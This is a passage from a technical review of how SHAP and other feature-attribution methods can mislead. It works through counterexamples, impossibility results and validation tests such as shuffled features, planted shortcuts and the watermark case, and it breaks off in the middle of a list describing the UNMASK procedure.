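Experts who see an explanation before giving their opinion may also become more confident than they should be. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect people's decisions. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, one of which contained real card payments. In each review, participants saw a model's risk score, then decided whether the case was risky and stated how confident they were. In most reviews they also saw, alongside the score, a chart of the four largest attributions, computed with one of eight versions of the Shapley value that differed in how they filled in absent features. The other reviews had no explanation, for comparison.

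The results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from reviews without an explanation.

| Version of the Shapley value | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference row of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 |

None of the eight versions measurably improved accuracy, but the fixed-average, conditional and counterfactual versions clearly raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead people to rely too much on a model. However, the experiment could have missed moderate effects on accuracy. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 for the marginal version, which KernelSHAP estimates.

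Participants also rated each explanation for clarity. They gave the highest ratings to the version that draws each absent feature separately, although this rule tends to produce many impossible rows. A high clarity rating therefore doesn't show that the calculation behind an explanation is sound.

The experiment tested decisions about cases rather than judgements of features, so it is only indirectly relevant to comparisons with expert judgements. Still, it gives a reason to collect experts' judgements before showing them the attributions. An expert who has seen a convincing chart may be more confident that its top features are useful without being more likely to be right.

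In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 online participants a small decision tree for disease risk. A person with both a fever and a cough had a risk of 80, compared with an average of 20, and the participants had to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the SHAP result. This suggests that many people find the Shapley rule natural. But the participants could see the whole tree, so they did not have to work out what the model used.

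### What a sound comparison needs

A sound comparison needs several experts who rank the features separately, without seeing any output from the model, and whose rankings are final before anyone computes attributions. None of the studies above clearly meets all these conditions and reports a correlation with the model. Kumar and colleagues came close but had one clinician, while Levy and colleagues had three independent annotators but reported no correlation. The experts should rank exactly the features that SHAP ranks, and the question they are asked should name the outcome the model predicts.

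The list should include implausible features, such as a row number or a column of random values. The classifier must also receive these features in training, and they can be used to test the attribution method too. If only 10 of 20 features were useful, six picked at random would all be useful about 0.5% of the time, instead of 34% to 40%. However, experts will rank the implausible features last and a reasonable classifier will mostly ignore them, which raises the correlation over the full list. Researchers should therefore report separately whether the implausible features received low attributions and how well the rankings match among the plausible ones.

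Researchers can get a chance baseline with little extra work by shuffling the SHAP ranking 10,000 times, as Levy and colleagues did for their annotators, and counting how often a shuffled ranking matches the experts at least as well as the real one. With ten features, chance produces a Spearman correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about 5% of the time. A harder baseline uses scores that a language model gives from the feature names alone. If the experts match the classifier no better than these scores do, general knowledge may explain the whole match.

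The experts' agreement with each other shows how high a correlation to expect. TabAgent's three annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.64. A fourth annotator who agreed with them equally well would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of their rankings. If SHAP reached 0.7 against that average, it would match the annotators about as well as another expert would, whereas 0.3 would leave a large difference to investigate.

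## What an attribution can and cannot show about a model's reasoning

Even when every Shapley value is exact, a classifier can use a feature that has zero attribution, changing a feature with a large attribution can leave the decision unchanged, and the leading features may not show how the classifier reasons. Readers of a SHAP ranking often assume the opposite in each case.

### "Zero attribution, so not used"

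Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two yes-or-no features in which the feature that fixes the output gets an attribution of zero. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$. All four combinations are equally common. To explain the row (1,1), the Shapley formula needs these values:

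| Known features | Possible outputs | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, −0.5, 1.5 | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1, 1.5 | 1.25 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

Learning that $x_1$ is 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average, zero. Learning $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so $x_2$ gets 0.25. But changing $x_2$ in this row has no effect, while changing $x_1$ moves the output from 1 to 1.5.

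Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Here $x_1$ forms such a set by itself, and $x_2$ belongs to none. They call attributions misleading when a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. In another of their examples, with three features, the only relevant feature gets zero and an irrelevant one gets −0.5. They also construct continuous models with the same problem, so it can occur without sudden jumps in the output.

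If the outputs for (0,0) and (0,1) are $p$ and $q$, the attribution of $x_1$ at (1,1) is $(4 - p - 3q)/8$, which is zero only when $p + 3q = 4$. Few trained models would meet that condition exactly, but coming close to it has almost the same effect. With $q = 1.4$ instead of 1.5, $x_1$ gets 0.04 and $x_2$ gets 0.24, so $x_2$ still ranks first even though it has no effect on this output.

Comparing with a single reference row does not solve the problem. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows that a feature with no influence on a prediction can still get an attribution of 1. This happens in the two-feature model when $p$ is 0, $q$ is 2 and the reference row is (0,0), where $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1.

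### What the zero does explain

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was meant to divide the difference between the output and the average among the features, not to identify which features guarantee an output. At (1,1), that difference is 0.25. Rows with $x_2 = 1$ have an average output of 1.25, against 0.25 for rows with $x_2 = 0$, so $x_2$ helps explain why this row is above average. Setting $x_1$ to 1 fixes the output at a value above the overall average but below the average for rows with $x_2 = 1$.

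Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, construct classifiers in which a feature crucial to a prediction has a Shapley value of zero, while a feature that plays no part in it has the largest. They reject the idea that Shapley values just measure a different kind of importance, and doubt that such values could have any meaning that would not mislead the people who use them.

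The reply seems right about what the number means, but the critics are right that people misread it. The attribution correctly explains why the output is above average, but someone who looks only at this row to find out whether the model uses $x_1$ will reach the wrong conclusion.

The average over many rows is less misleading:

| Row | Output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
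| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0,0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A ranking over all four rows shows that the model uses both features. It puts $x_2$ first, although switching either feature changes the output by an average of 1. Switching $x_1$ changes the output by 0.5 or 1.5, depending on $x_2$, and switching $x_2$ changes it by 2 or 0, depending on $x_1$.

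Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant published findings based on SHAP. They also reject the suggestion that experts in the field can confirm SHAP results, because experts can easily be wrong about complex models. Their examples are stronger evidence against explanations of single rows than against rankings over whole datasets.

They propose to keep the Shapley formula but give a coalition the value 1 if its features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant in their sense, but the attributions no longer reflect the size of an effect. In a model with the score $0.1 + 0.4a + 0.001b$, guaranteeing the exact score for (1,1) requires both features, so each gets 0.5. An analyst can avoid this by ignoring differences below some threshold, but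 then the attributions depend on the threshold.

The researchers compared their version, nuSHAP, with the SHAP library on eleven datasets. They scored agreement on the top five features from 0 to 1, giving the highest ranks the most weight. Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers. The paper describes these results as essentially no correlation, which fits the digits but not the irises. Low agreement would not show which ranking is wrong, because the two methods measure different things. nuSHAP also checked its guarantees only against the rows that SHAP had sampled, so a feature value that appeared in very few of those rows could pass by chance.

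### When a zero average does mean that a feature is unused

If the features are independent and the explained rows cover every combination, a mean absolute SHAP value of exactly zero does show that the classifier ignores a feature. With independent features, any score can be split into an overall average, a part for each single feature, a part for each pair, and so on. Each part averages to zero over any one of its features. The Shapley value divides each part equally among the features in it:

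$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{f_T(x)}{|T|},$$

where $f_T$ is the part that belongs to the set of features $T$. In the two-feature model, at (1,1), the part for $x_1$ alone is 0.25 and the part for the pair is −0.5. Half of −0.5 cancels the 0.25.

This cancellation cannot happen in every row, because the parts are uncorrelated with each other. The average squared attribution is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_j^2\bigr] = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_T)}{|T|^2}.$$

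No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every part that involves feature $j$ is zero, which means the score doesn't depend on that feature.

A small mean absolute SHAP value is much weaker evidence than a zero that a classifier doesn't rely on a feature, because SHAP splits the effect of an interaction among all the features involved. Suppose seven independent features each take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the score is $0.5 + 0.3\,x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6 + 0.06\,x_7$. Changing any of the first six features moves the score by 0.6, while changing the seventh moves it by 0.12. But the first six have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05 each and the seventh has 0.06, so the seventh ranks first. TabAgent's trees are deep enough to produce interactions among six features.

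Correlation removes the guarantee even for an exact zero. Suppose only the rows (0,0) and (1,1) ever occur, in equal numbers, and a classifier gives these scores:

| $a$ | $b$ | Score | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | No |

The classifier uses $a$, since changing $a$ alone in either real row moves the score by 0.1. With both real rows as the background, the marginal value function for (1,1) is 0.5 for the empty coalition, 0.55 for $a$ alone, 0.95 for $b$ alone, and 0.9 for both together. Feature $a$ adds 0.05 when it joins first and subtracts 0.05 when it joins second, so its attribution is zero. The same happens for (0,0), where the values are 0.5, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.1, in the same order. The mean absolute SHAP value of $a$ over the dataset is therefore zero. Its attribution would be 0.05 for both (1,0)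 and (0,1), but the dataset contains neither row.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* addresses the narrower question of whether a feature influences the output on rows that can occur. By that standard $a$ may be safe to drop, because $b$ alone determines both real scores. The paper's guarantee requires scrambling the columns, which would also reveal that the classifier uses $a$. All four combinations of $a$ and $b$ would then occur, and the mean absolute Shapley value of $a$ would be 0.025.

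### "Large attribution, so changing the feature would change the decision"

If an attribution is exact and comes from the marginal value function, a nonzero value shows that the classifier uses the feature. But changing the feature may not change the output for the row being explained. In the model of Létoffé and colleagues, for example, $x_2$ has the only nonzero attribution at (1,1), and changing it there doesn't change the output.

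The score can change without changing the decision. Suppose the spam filter blocks messages that score above 0.5, and the average message has two links. A daytime message with nine links scores 0.9, and links have an attribution of 0.7. Removing three links lowers the score to 0.6, so the filter still blocks the message.

A shortlist depends on the order of the scores, so a feature can have a large attribution without affecting which tools are shortlisted. For example, if TabAgent's classifier added 0.2 to every candidate's score whenever `api_missing` was true, the order would stay the same.

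Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about what attributions reveal when a user wants to know how a model responds to changes near a given input. The idea is easiest to see with a single feature. Here are two spam filters that use only the number of links, which ranges from zero to four, with each number equally common:

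| Links | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from filter A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Score from filter B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both filters have an average score of 0.3 and give a message with two links a score of 0.5, so links have an attribution of 0.2 in both. But adding a link raises the score in filter A and lowers it in filter B.

Any rule that uses the attribution to guess the effect of another link must treat the two filters alike. If the rule gives "raises" with probability $r$, it is correct for A with probability $r$ and for B with probability $1-r$. Its average accuracy over the two filters is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

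The theorem extends this to many features and to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, so SHAP has both properties. Integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, has them too.

The proof needs two further assumptions. In outline, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the explained input places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. The background must also include enough cases away from that input for changes there to affect the average. Neural networks easily satisfy the first assumption. Under these conditions, for any test based on the attributions,

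$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the test gives a negative result when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case values over the possible models.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision. The other is checking whether a model depends on a spurious feature. In their experiments, KernelSHAP often did little better than random guessing on such tasks. The experiments matter because the theorem alone shows only that attributions can fail for some model in the class, and such a model might be contrived.

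The result doesn't apply if the user already knows that the model is simple. In a linear model, dividing a feature's marginal attribution by the feature's distance from its average gives the coefficient, and therefore the effect of any change to that feature. For more complicated models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs altered to answer it. To find out whether another link would raise the score, an analyst can add one and compare the scores.

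### How much an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation tells someone who already knows the kind of model and its prediction. They take all the models of that kind that would give the same prediction, then keep only those that would also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one.

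Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, one draws $n$ inputs, labels each −1 or 1 by coin toss, finds the function in the set that best matches the labels, and averages the quality of the match over many draws. If the models that share an explanation can fit random labels as well as the full set of models can, the explanation places no useful limit on the model's behaviour elsewhere, even if it rules out a few models.

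A likely reason SHAP can fail this test is that an explanation gives too few equations to determine the coalition values. It gives one equation for each of the $d$ features, but even when the prediction is known, these equations involve $2^d - 1$ unknown coalition values. For TabAgent's 13 fields, that is 13 equations and 8,191 unknowns.

Günther and colleagues prove that an exact SHAP explanation is never informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. With the marginal value function, the attributions for a row depend only on the overall average score and the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with that row. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using tiny regions that avoid all those inputs. Its scores outside those regions can then be set to produce the required attributions.

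The same is true even of models that add up one function per feature, if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models, but only for the feature's value in the explained row. For example, an attribution of 0.2 for two links is correct in both filter A and filter B, but it does not show the effect of a third link.

If the trees have a fixed maximum depth $K$, SHAP explanations do become informative. The proof uses a sample of at least $2^K$ points, which makes it hard to apply to TabAgent. A single tree that computed the same scores as TabAgent's 300 trees of depth six might need a depth of 1,800, and no sample could have $2^{1800}$ points. The theorem covers the classifier in principle, but it does not establish how much a SHAP explanation of the classifier reveals in practice.

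One objection is that an explanation of a single decision need not reveal anything about other cases. Günther and colleagues reply that SHAP calculates the explanation from the model's scores on other inputs, so it should be possible to judge the explanation by what it reveals about those inputs. The objection still holds for someone who only wants to divide one score among the features, because the division is correct by its own definition, but a loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs more than that.

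They suggest that developers disclose how simple or smooth a model is, or how far from the explained input an explanation remains valid. They prove that the second approach works for explanations based on gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, but they do not prove this for SHAP. They doubt that, without this information, these explanations are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

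### "These features lead, so the model reasons this way"

KernelSHAP uses only the classifier's inputs and scores, so two programs that return the same score for every input get the same attributions. The two versions of the spam filter therefore get the same attributions, even though one adds up each score and the other looks it up in a table.

Some researchers consider it a strength that models with the same outputs get the same attributions. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes this property, called implementation invariance, as one of two requirements that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attributions of neural networks. They argue that an attribution assigns credit or blame for the output to the inputs, so it should not depend on how the network is built. This makes sense for an applicant who only cares what the bank's model responds to. But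 it also means that attributions provide no evidence about which of two internal procedures a model uses if both give the same outputs.

The best-known form of TreeSHAP is a partial exception, because it follows the branches of the trees. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 40% of rows are (1,1), 40% are (0,0), 10% are (1,0), and 10% are (0,1). If the tree splits on $a$ first, and on $b$ only when $a$ is 1, this form of TreeSHAP gives $a$ 0.45 and $b$ 0.15 for the row (1,1). If the tree splits on $b$ first, the two attributions swap, although the function is the same. The difference between the attributions comes from the order of the splits, but a reader who doesn't know the order could easily mistake it for a difference in how much the output depends on each feature.

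Attributions also leave out much of what the function does with its inputs. The three-feature classifier with the score $0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab$ had attributions of 0.5 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$ on the row (1,1,1), with (0,0,0) as the baseline. Part of that score depends on having $a$ and $b$ together. A classifier with the score $0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b$ has the same attributions, even though each of its features contributes the same amount whatever the value of the other.

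Averaging over more rows need not reveal the difference. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 half the time, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.25 and 0.15 for both classifiers:

| Classifier | Size of $a$'s attribution | Mean | Size of $b$'s attribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the $ab$ term | 0.225 or 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.125 or 0.175 | 0.15 |
| Without it | always 0.25 | 0.25 | always 0.15 | 0.15 |

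The individual attributions would reveal the interaction, because the attributions for $a$ vary among rows in which $a$ has the same value. A bar chart of averages, like the one in TabAgent, removes that variation. To show whether features interact, an analyst has to publish the spread of the attributions as well or measure the interactions directly.

A feature can also have a large attribution without being evidence for the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that SHAP gives nonzero importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but help a model correct another feature. Suppose half of all messages, spam and honest alike, have a footer with four links. A filter could add 0.1 to its spam score for each link in the message and subtract 0.1 for each link in the footer, so that only the other links count. The footer count would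 get an attribution of −0.2 in messages with a footer and 0.2 in the rest. The filter uses the footer count only to cancel the footer links, but a reader might conclude that it treats footers as a sign of honest mail.

Attributions are better at ruling out explanations of a model's reasoning than at confirming one. Any correct account of how the classifier works must be consistent with the attributions the analyst found. If someone claims that the spam filter uses only links, an exactly computed nonzero attribution for arrival at night refutes the claim. But a ranking with links at the top could come from a filter that computes a sum, uses a lookup table, corrects for footers, or follows one of many other procedures.

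### A classifier that imitates another model

TabAgent's classifier learned from a language-model agent's records, and its leading features include the agent's own notes, such as Next Action. The attributions cannot show that the agent chooses tools by following these notes, because KernelSHAP never runs the agent.

Suppose one agent reads its Next Action note and chooses tools accordingly, while another chooses them directly from the task and writes the same note as a commentary that has no effect on its choice. If the two agents leave identical records, the same training procedure with the same seed produces the same classifier for both, with the same Shapley values. Those values therefore can't show whether the notes cause the choice or only predict it.

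Levy and colleagues rule out one source of confusion by using only features available at the time of the decision, and their code includes tests for leaks from later steps. The Next Action note in the blender example contains no tool names, so it cannot be a summary of a choice the agent had already recorded. The note and the choice could still have a common cause, such as the language model's understanding of the task.

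The notes may well have some influence in this agent. When Levy and colleagues tested smaller language models as replacements for the shortlisting step, they gave the models the same description of the agent's state that the original shortlister received. If that description includes the notes, the models could have used them. But this evidence comes from the agent's design, and it would be just as strong if the classifier ignored the notes completely.

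The features are also sometimes a language model's interpretations rather than the agent's own words. Levy and colleagues call theirs "textual interpretations of execution-trace fields" and describe the language model that extracts them as a post-hoc explainer of the agent's decisions. A high attribution for such a feature shows that the classifier uses the interpretation, which could be clearer or more complete than anything the agent relied on.

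Successful imitation does not show that the classifier and the agent work in the same way. If a task needed five tools, Levy and colleagues checked how many of them were among the classifier's top five. With paraphrased rows in the training data, the classifier found between 61% (Spotify) and 96% (SimpleNote) of the needed tools. Its attributions describe how it scores the tools, even when its choices differ from the agent's.

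The agent completed 27.1% of 24 held-out tasks, averaged over repeated runs, when the classifier replaced the language-model shortlister, compared with 29.2% with the original shortlister. The standard error of the difference was 9.1 percentage points, so the test is too small to show that the two perform equally well. Even identical success rates would not show how each one chose its tools.

Another experiment by Levy and colleagues makes it less likely that the classifier has captured one model's reasoning. On a set of customer-service tasks, they trained classifiers on the records of four agents that were identical except for the language model inside. On average, a classifier found 76.6% of the required tools when tested on the agent it had learned from and 73.5% when tested on one of the others. They infer that the classifiers learned mainly what the tasks require, not the habits of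 a particular language model. If so, the features that such a classifier uses are better evidence of which information identifies the right tools than of how any of the four language models found them.

For TabAgent's classifier, accurate Shapley values would show that its scores on new tasks respond to the agent's notes. They would also show that, compared with the chosen background, the leading notes account for a larger average share of the scores than the user's request does. This would refute the idea that the classifier only matches tool descriptions to the request. To learn whether the agent itself depends on its notes, someone would have to edit them and run the agent again.

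## Testing an attribution by changing labels, inputs and training data

A SHAP ranking is difficult to prove wrong because, for most classifiers, nobody knows the right ranking. Analysts can get around this by changing the data in a way whose effect they can predict or measure. The main tests of this kind answer different questions:

| Test | New classifier? | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle a feature and retrain | Yes | Usefulness: whether the feature earns more attribution than noise would |
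| Plant a known shortcut | Yes | Use: whether the attribution method detects a use that the analyst has confirmed |
| Edit a feature in realistic rows | No | Use: whether this classifier responds to the feature |
| Remove a feature and retrain | Yes | Usefulness: whether a new classifier does worse without the feature |

### How much attribution noise can earn

Classifiers learn chance patterns, so a useless feature can receive attribution. An analyst can estimate how much by shuffling the labels among the training rows and retraining. Shuffling the labels makes every feature uninformative, but with no real pattern to learn, the new classifier may fit more noise than the original did. Shuffling one feature's values instead of the labels keeps the other features informative.

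*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* shuffles features, not labels, in what it calls a shuffled-label control. The dataset has 199 peptides (short protein fragments from tumours), each labelled by whether it provoked an immune response. Three of the seven features are categorical: the source gene, the tumour type, and the HLA allele, which is the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide on the cell's surface. There are 173 genes and 31 alleles. The author fitted twelve kinds of classifier and computed their SHAP values. The author then shuffled all three categorical columns, refitted the classifiers and repeated the SHAP analysis, five times for each kind.

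In the five kinds of classifier that learn a separate weight for every gene, the gene received far more attribution than any other feature. The last column shows the gene's share of the total attribution divided by the share that shuffled genes received.

| Classifier | Gene's share of attribution | Real share ÷ shuffled share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 81.7% | 1.04 |
| Neural network | 71.8% | 1.01 |
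| Support vector machine | 70.7% | 1.45 |
| Linear model fitted by stochastic gradient descent | 69.1% | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7% | 1.00 |

In four of the five, randomly assigned genes received as much attribution as the real ones. In the six tree-based classifiers, the gene received at most 3.7% of the attribution. The HLA allele ranked first with 37% to 60%, which was 2.3 to 4.3 times as much as shuffled alleles received.

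The linear classifiers used the gene, since they learned a weight for each gene, usually from a single peptide. The paper describes the gene's large attribution as an artifact of having so many categories, but it is misleading only as a measure of usefulness. The shuffled columns show that the attribution is not evidence that the gene helps to predict new cases.

Computing SHAP values on held-out rows might have revealed the problem without any shuffling. The study computed them on the same 199 rows it used to fit the classifiers, and 153 of those rows are peptides from genes that occur nowhere else in the table. If such a peptide were held out, the classifier would have learned no weight for its gene, so the gene's attribution would probably be small.

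A useful feature can also fail this control. In linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate of the twelve classifiers, no feature beat its shuffled version. Yet the HLA allele helped this classifier. Without the gene column, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 0.713, and removing the allele as well lowered this to 0.649.

Comparing shares can also distort the result, because the study shuffled the three columns together. Suppose the gene and the allele each have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.10, and shuffling leaves the gene at 0.10 but lowers the allele to 0.05. The gene's share then rises from 50% to 67% only because the allele's value fell. Comparing the SHAP values themselves, and shuffling one column at a time, would avoid this.

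With only five shuffles, there is also a one in six chance that the real attribution of a pure noise feature exceeds all five shuffled ones. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 shuffles.

TabAgent's prose fields resemble the gene column, because each progress summary probably occurs in only one decision. To test Next Action, someone could shuffle its text among decisions, giving all the candidates in a decision the same text, and retrain the classifier. If the shuffled text received about as much attribution as the real text, Next Action's high rank would be weak evidence that it is useful.

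### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but that the developers did not intend the classifier to use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that should distinguish waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance but relies on the background. Researchers can plant a shortcut, confirm that the classifier uses it, and check whether the attributions reveal it.

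Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To test whether a network relied on a shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

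They then tested four gradient-based attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation. The gradient-based methods could reveal a tag or stripes to someone who already suspected them and looked at images containing them. These methods were less effective for the blurred background, and they sometimes pointed to a shortcut the network did not use. When the images contained no shortcut, none of the explanations reliably distinguished the spurious networks from the normal ones.

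A study by Adebayo and colleagues gave a similar result. They asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. None of the three explanation methods helped the people who weren't told detect that a network relied on a shortcut. Among those who were told, only a method based on human-defined concepts helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) later reached a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods, using a measure that can compare different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown.

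Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP on tables. An unsuspected shortcut may be easier to notice in a table because the ranking names every column. A message's serial number near the top would look odd even to someone who wasn't searching for it. But a shortcut can also be hidden inside a column. If a phrase in one of TabAgent's prose fields revealed the answer, the ranking would show only that the field had a large attribution, which experts might find reasonable.

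In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested their attribution method on classifiers that depended on a shortcut to different degrees. The method covers up a visible concept, such as a smile, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. As the shortcut, they added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to a share of the training images. They trained a separate classifier at each of eleven shares from 0% to 100%. The more a classifier depended on the blocks, the more accuracy it lost on images without them.

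They checked whether the average attribution of real concepts fell as dependence on the block grew, but did not measure the attribution of the block itself. A strong positive correlation in the table means that the average fell. The first dataset contains faces, and the second contains objects and scenes.

| Attribution method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV, which looks for concepts inside the network | 0.27 | −0.42 |
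| PCBM, a simpler stand-in model (ResNet-18 version) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (CLIP version) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM (SigLIP version) | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek gave the right pattern on both datasets. That is encouraging, but a method whose attributions shrank for every feature, including the block, would also have passed. The result is also less surprising than the gap in the table suggests, because Hide and Seek directly measures what the classifier uses by changing the image and recording the response. The test did not include SHAP.

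A similar experiment would work for SHAP on tabular data. An analyst could add a yes-or-no column that matches the label in a chosen share of rows and is random in the rest, then train a classifier at each share. Flipping the column in held-out rows would measure how much each classifier uses it. If the column is "yes" in half the explained rows and half the background rows, and its effect does not depend on the other features, its exact mean absolute SHAP value is half the change in score caused by flipping it. A much smaller value could come from an interaction or a software setting that drops features. The analyst should use the marginal value function, because the conditional one can assign a nonzero value to a column that the classifier ignores.

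### The watermark story

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method, to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. They concluded from this that the classifier relied on the watermark, and the case became a prominent example of what people can find with attributions.

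In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such highlighting depends on what a network has learned. They made three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below give the chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

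| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row clearly relied on the watermark, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated a dog. Clark and colleagues then tried five attribution methods, including LRP with the 2019 settings and Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. For all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent.

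The watermark's presence explained between 42% and 72% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method and the networks compared. In the comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%. Attribution to the watermark was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

LRP would therefore probably have highlighted the watermark in the horse photographs even if the classifier had not learned to associate it with horses. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the highlighting is weak evidence of that. Stronger evidence would come from removing the watermark from horse photographs, or adding it to car photographs, and checking whether the classification changes.

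Clark and colleagues conclude that most of the attribution comes from salience, or how much a structure stands out in the image. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also picked out the watermark. They found a similar pattern in 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, where the shortcut was the brightness of the whole image. Four of the five methods gave brightness more attribution in brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained.

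These results show that a large attribution is poor evidence that a feature is useful, but they show less clearly whether it is poor evidence that a network uses the feature. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on images without watermarks and 0.85 when most of the dogs had one, so the watermark affected their outputs. Networks trained with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs could have used it to correct the pixels underneath. The watermark's large attribution could therefore reflect use in all three groups.

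Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP now gave the watermark area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent, which is harder to defend. The baseline may be the cause for Gradient SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that many gradient-based methods compare the input with zeros, which mean black in the usual coding and white in the reversed one. A bright watermark is far from black but close to white. KernelSHAP avoids this problem when it uses real background rows, because recoding a column changes the explained and background rows alike.

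### Editing realistic inputs

The most direct way to test whether the classifier uses a feature is to change that feature in one row, leave the others alone, and compare the classifier's scores before and after. The edited row should still be realistic, which is impossible when two features always change together, as links and underlined phrases do.

Text adds another difficulty, because a pattern such as negation has no column of its own. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated procedure for finding such patterns and testing whether a classifier uses them:

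1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
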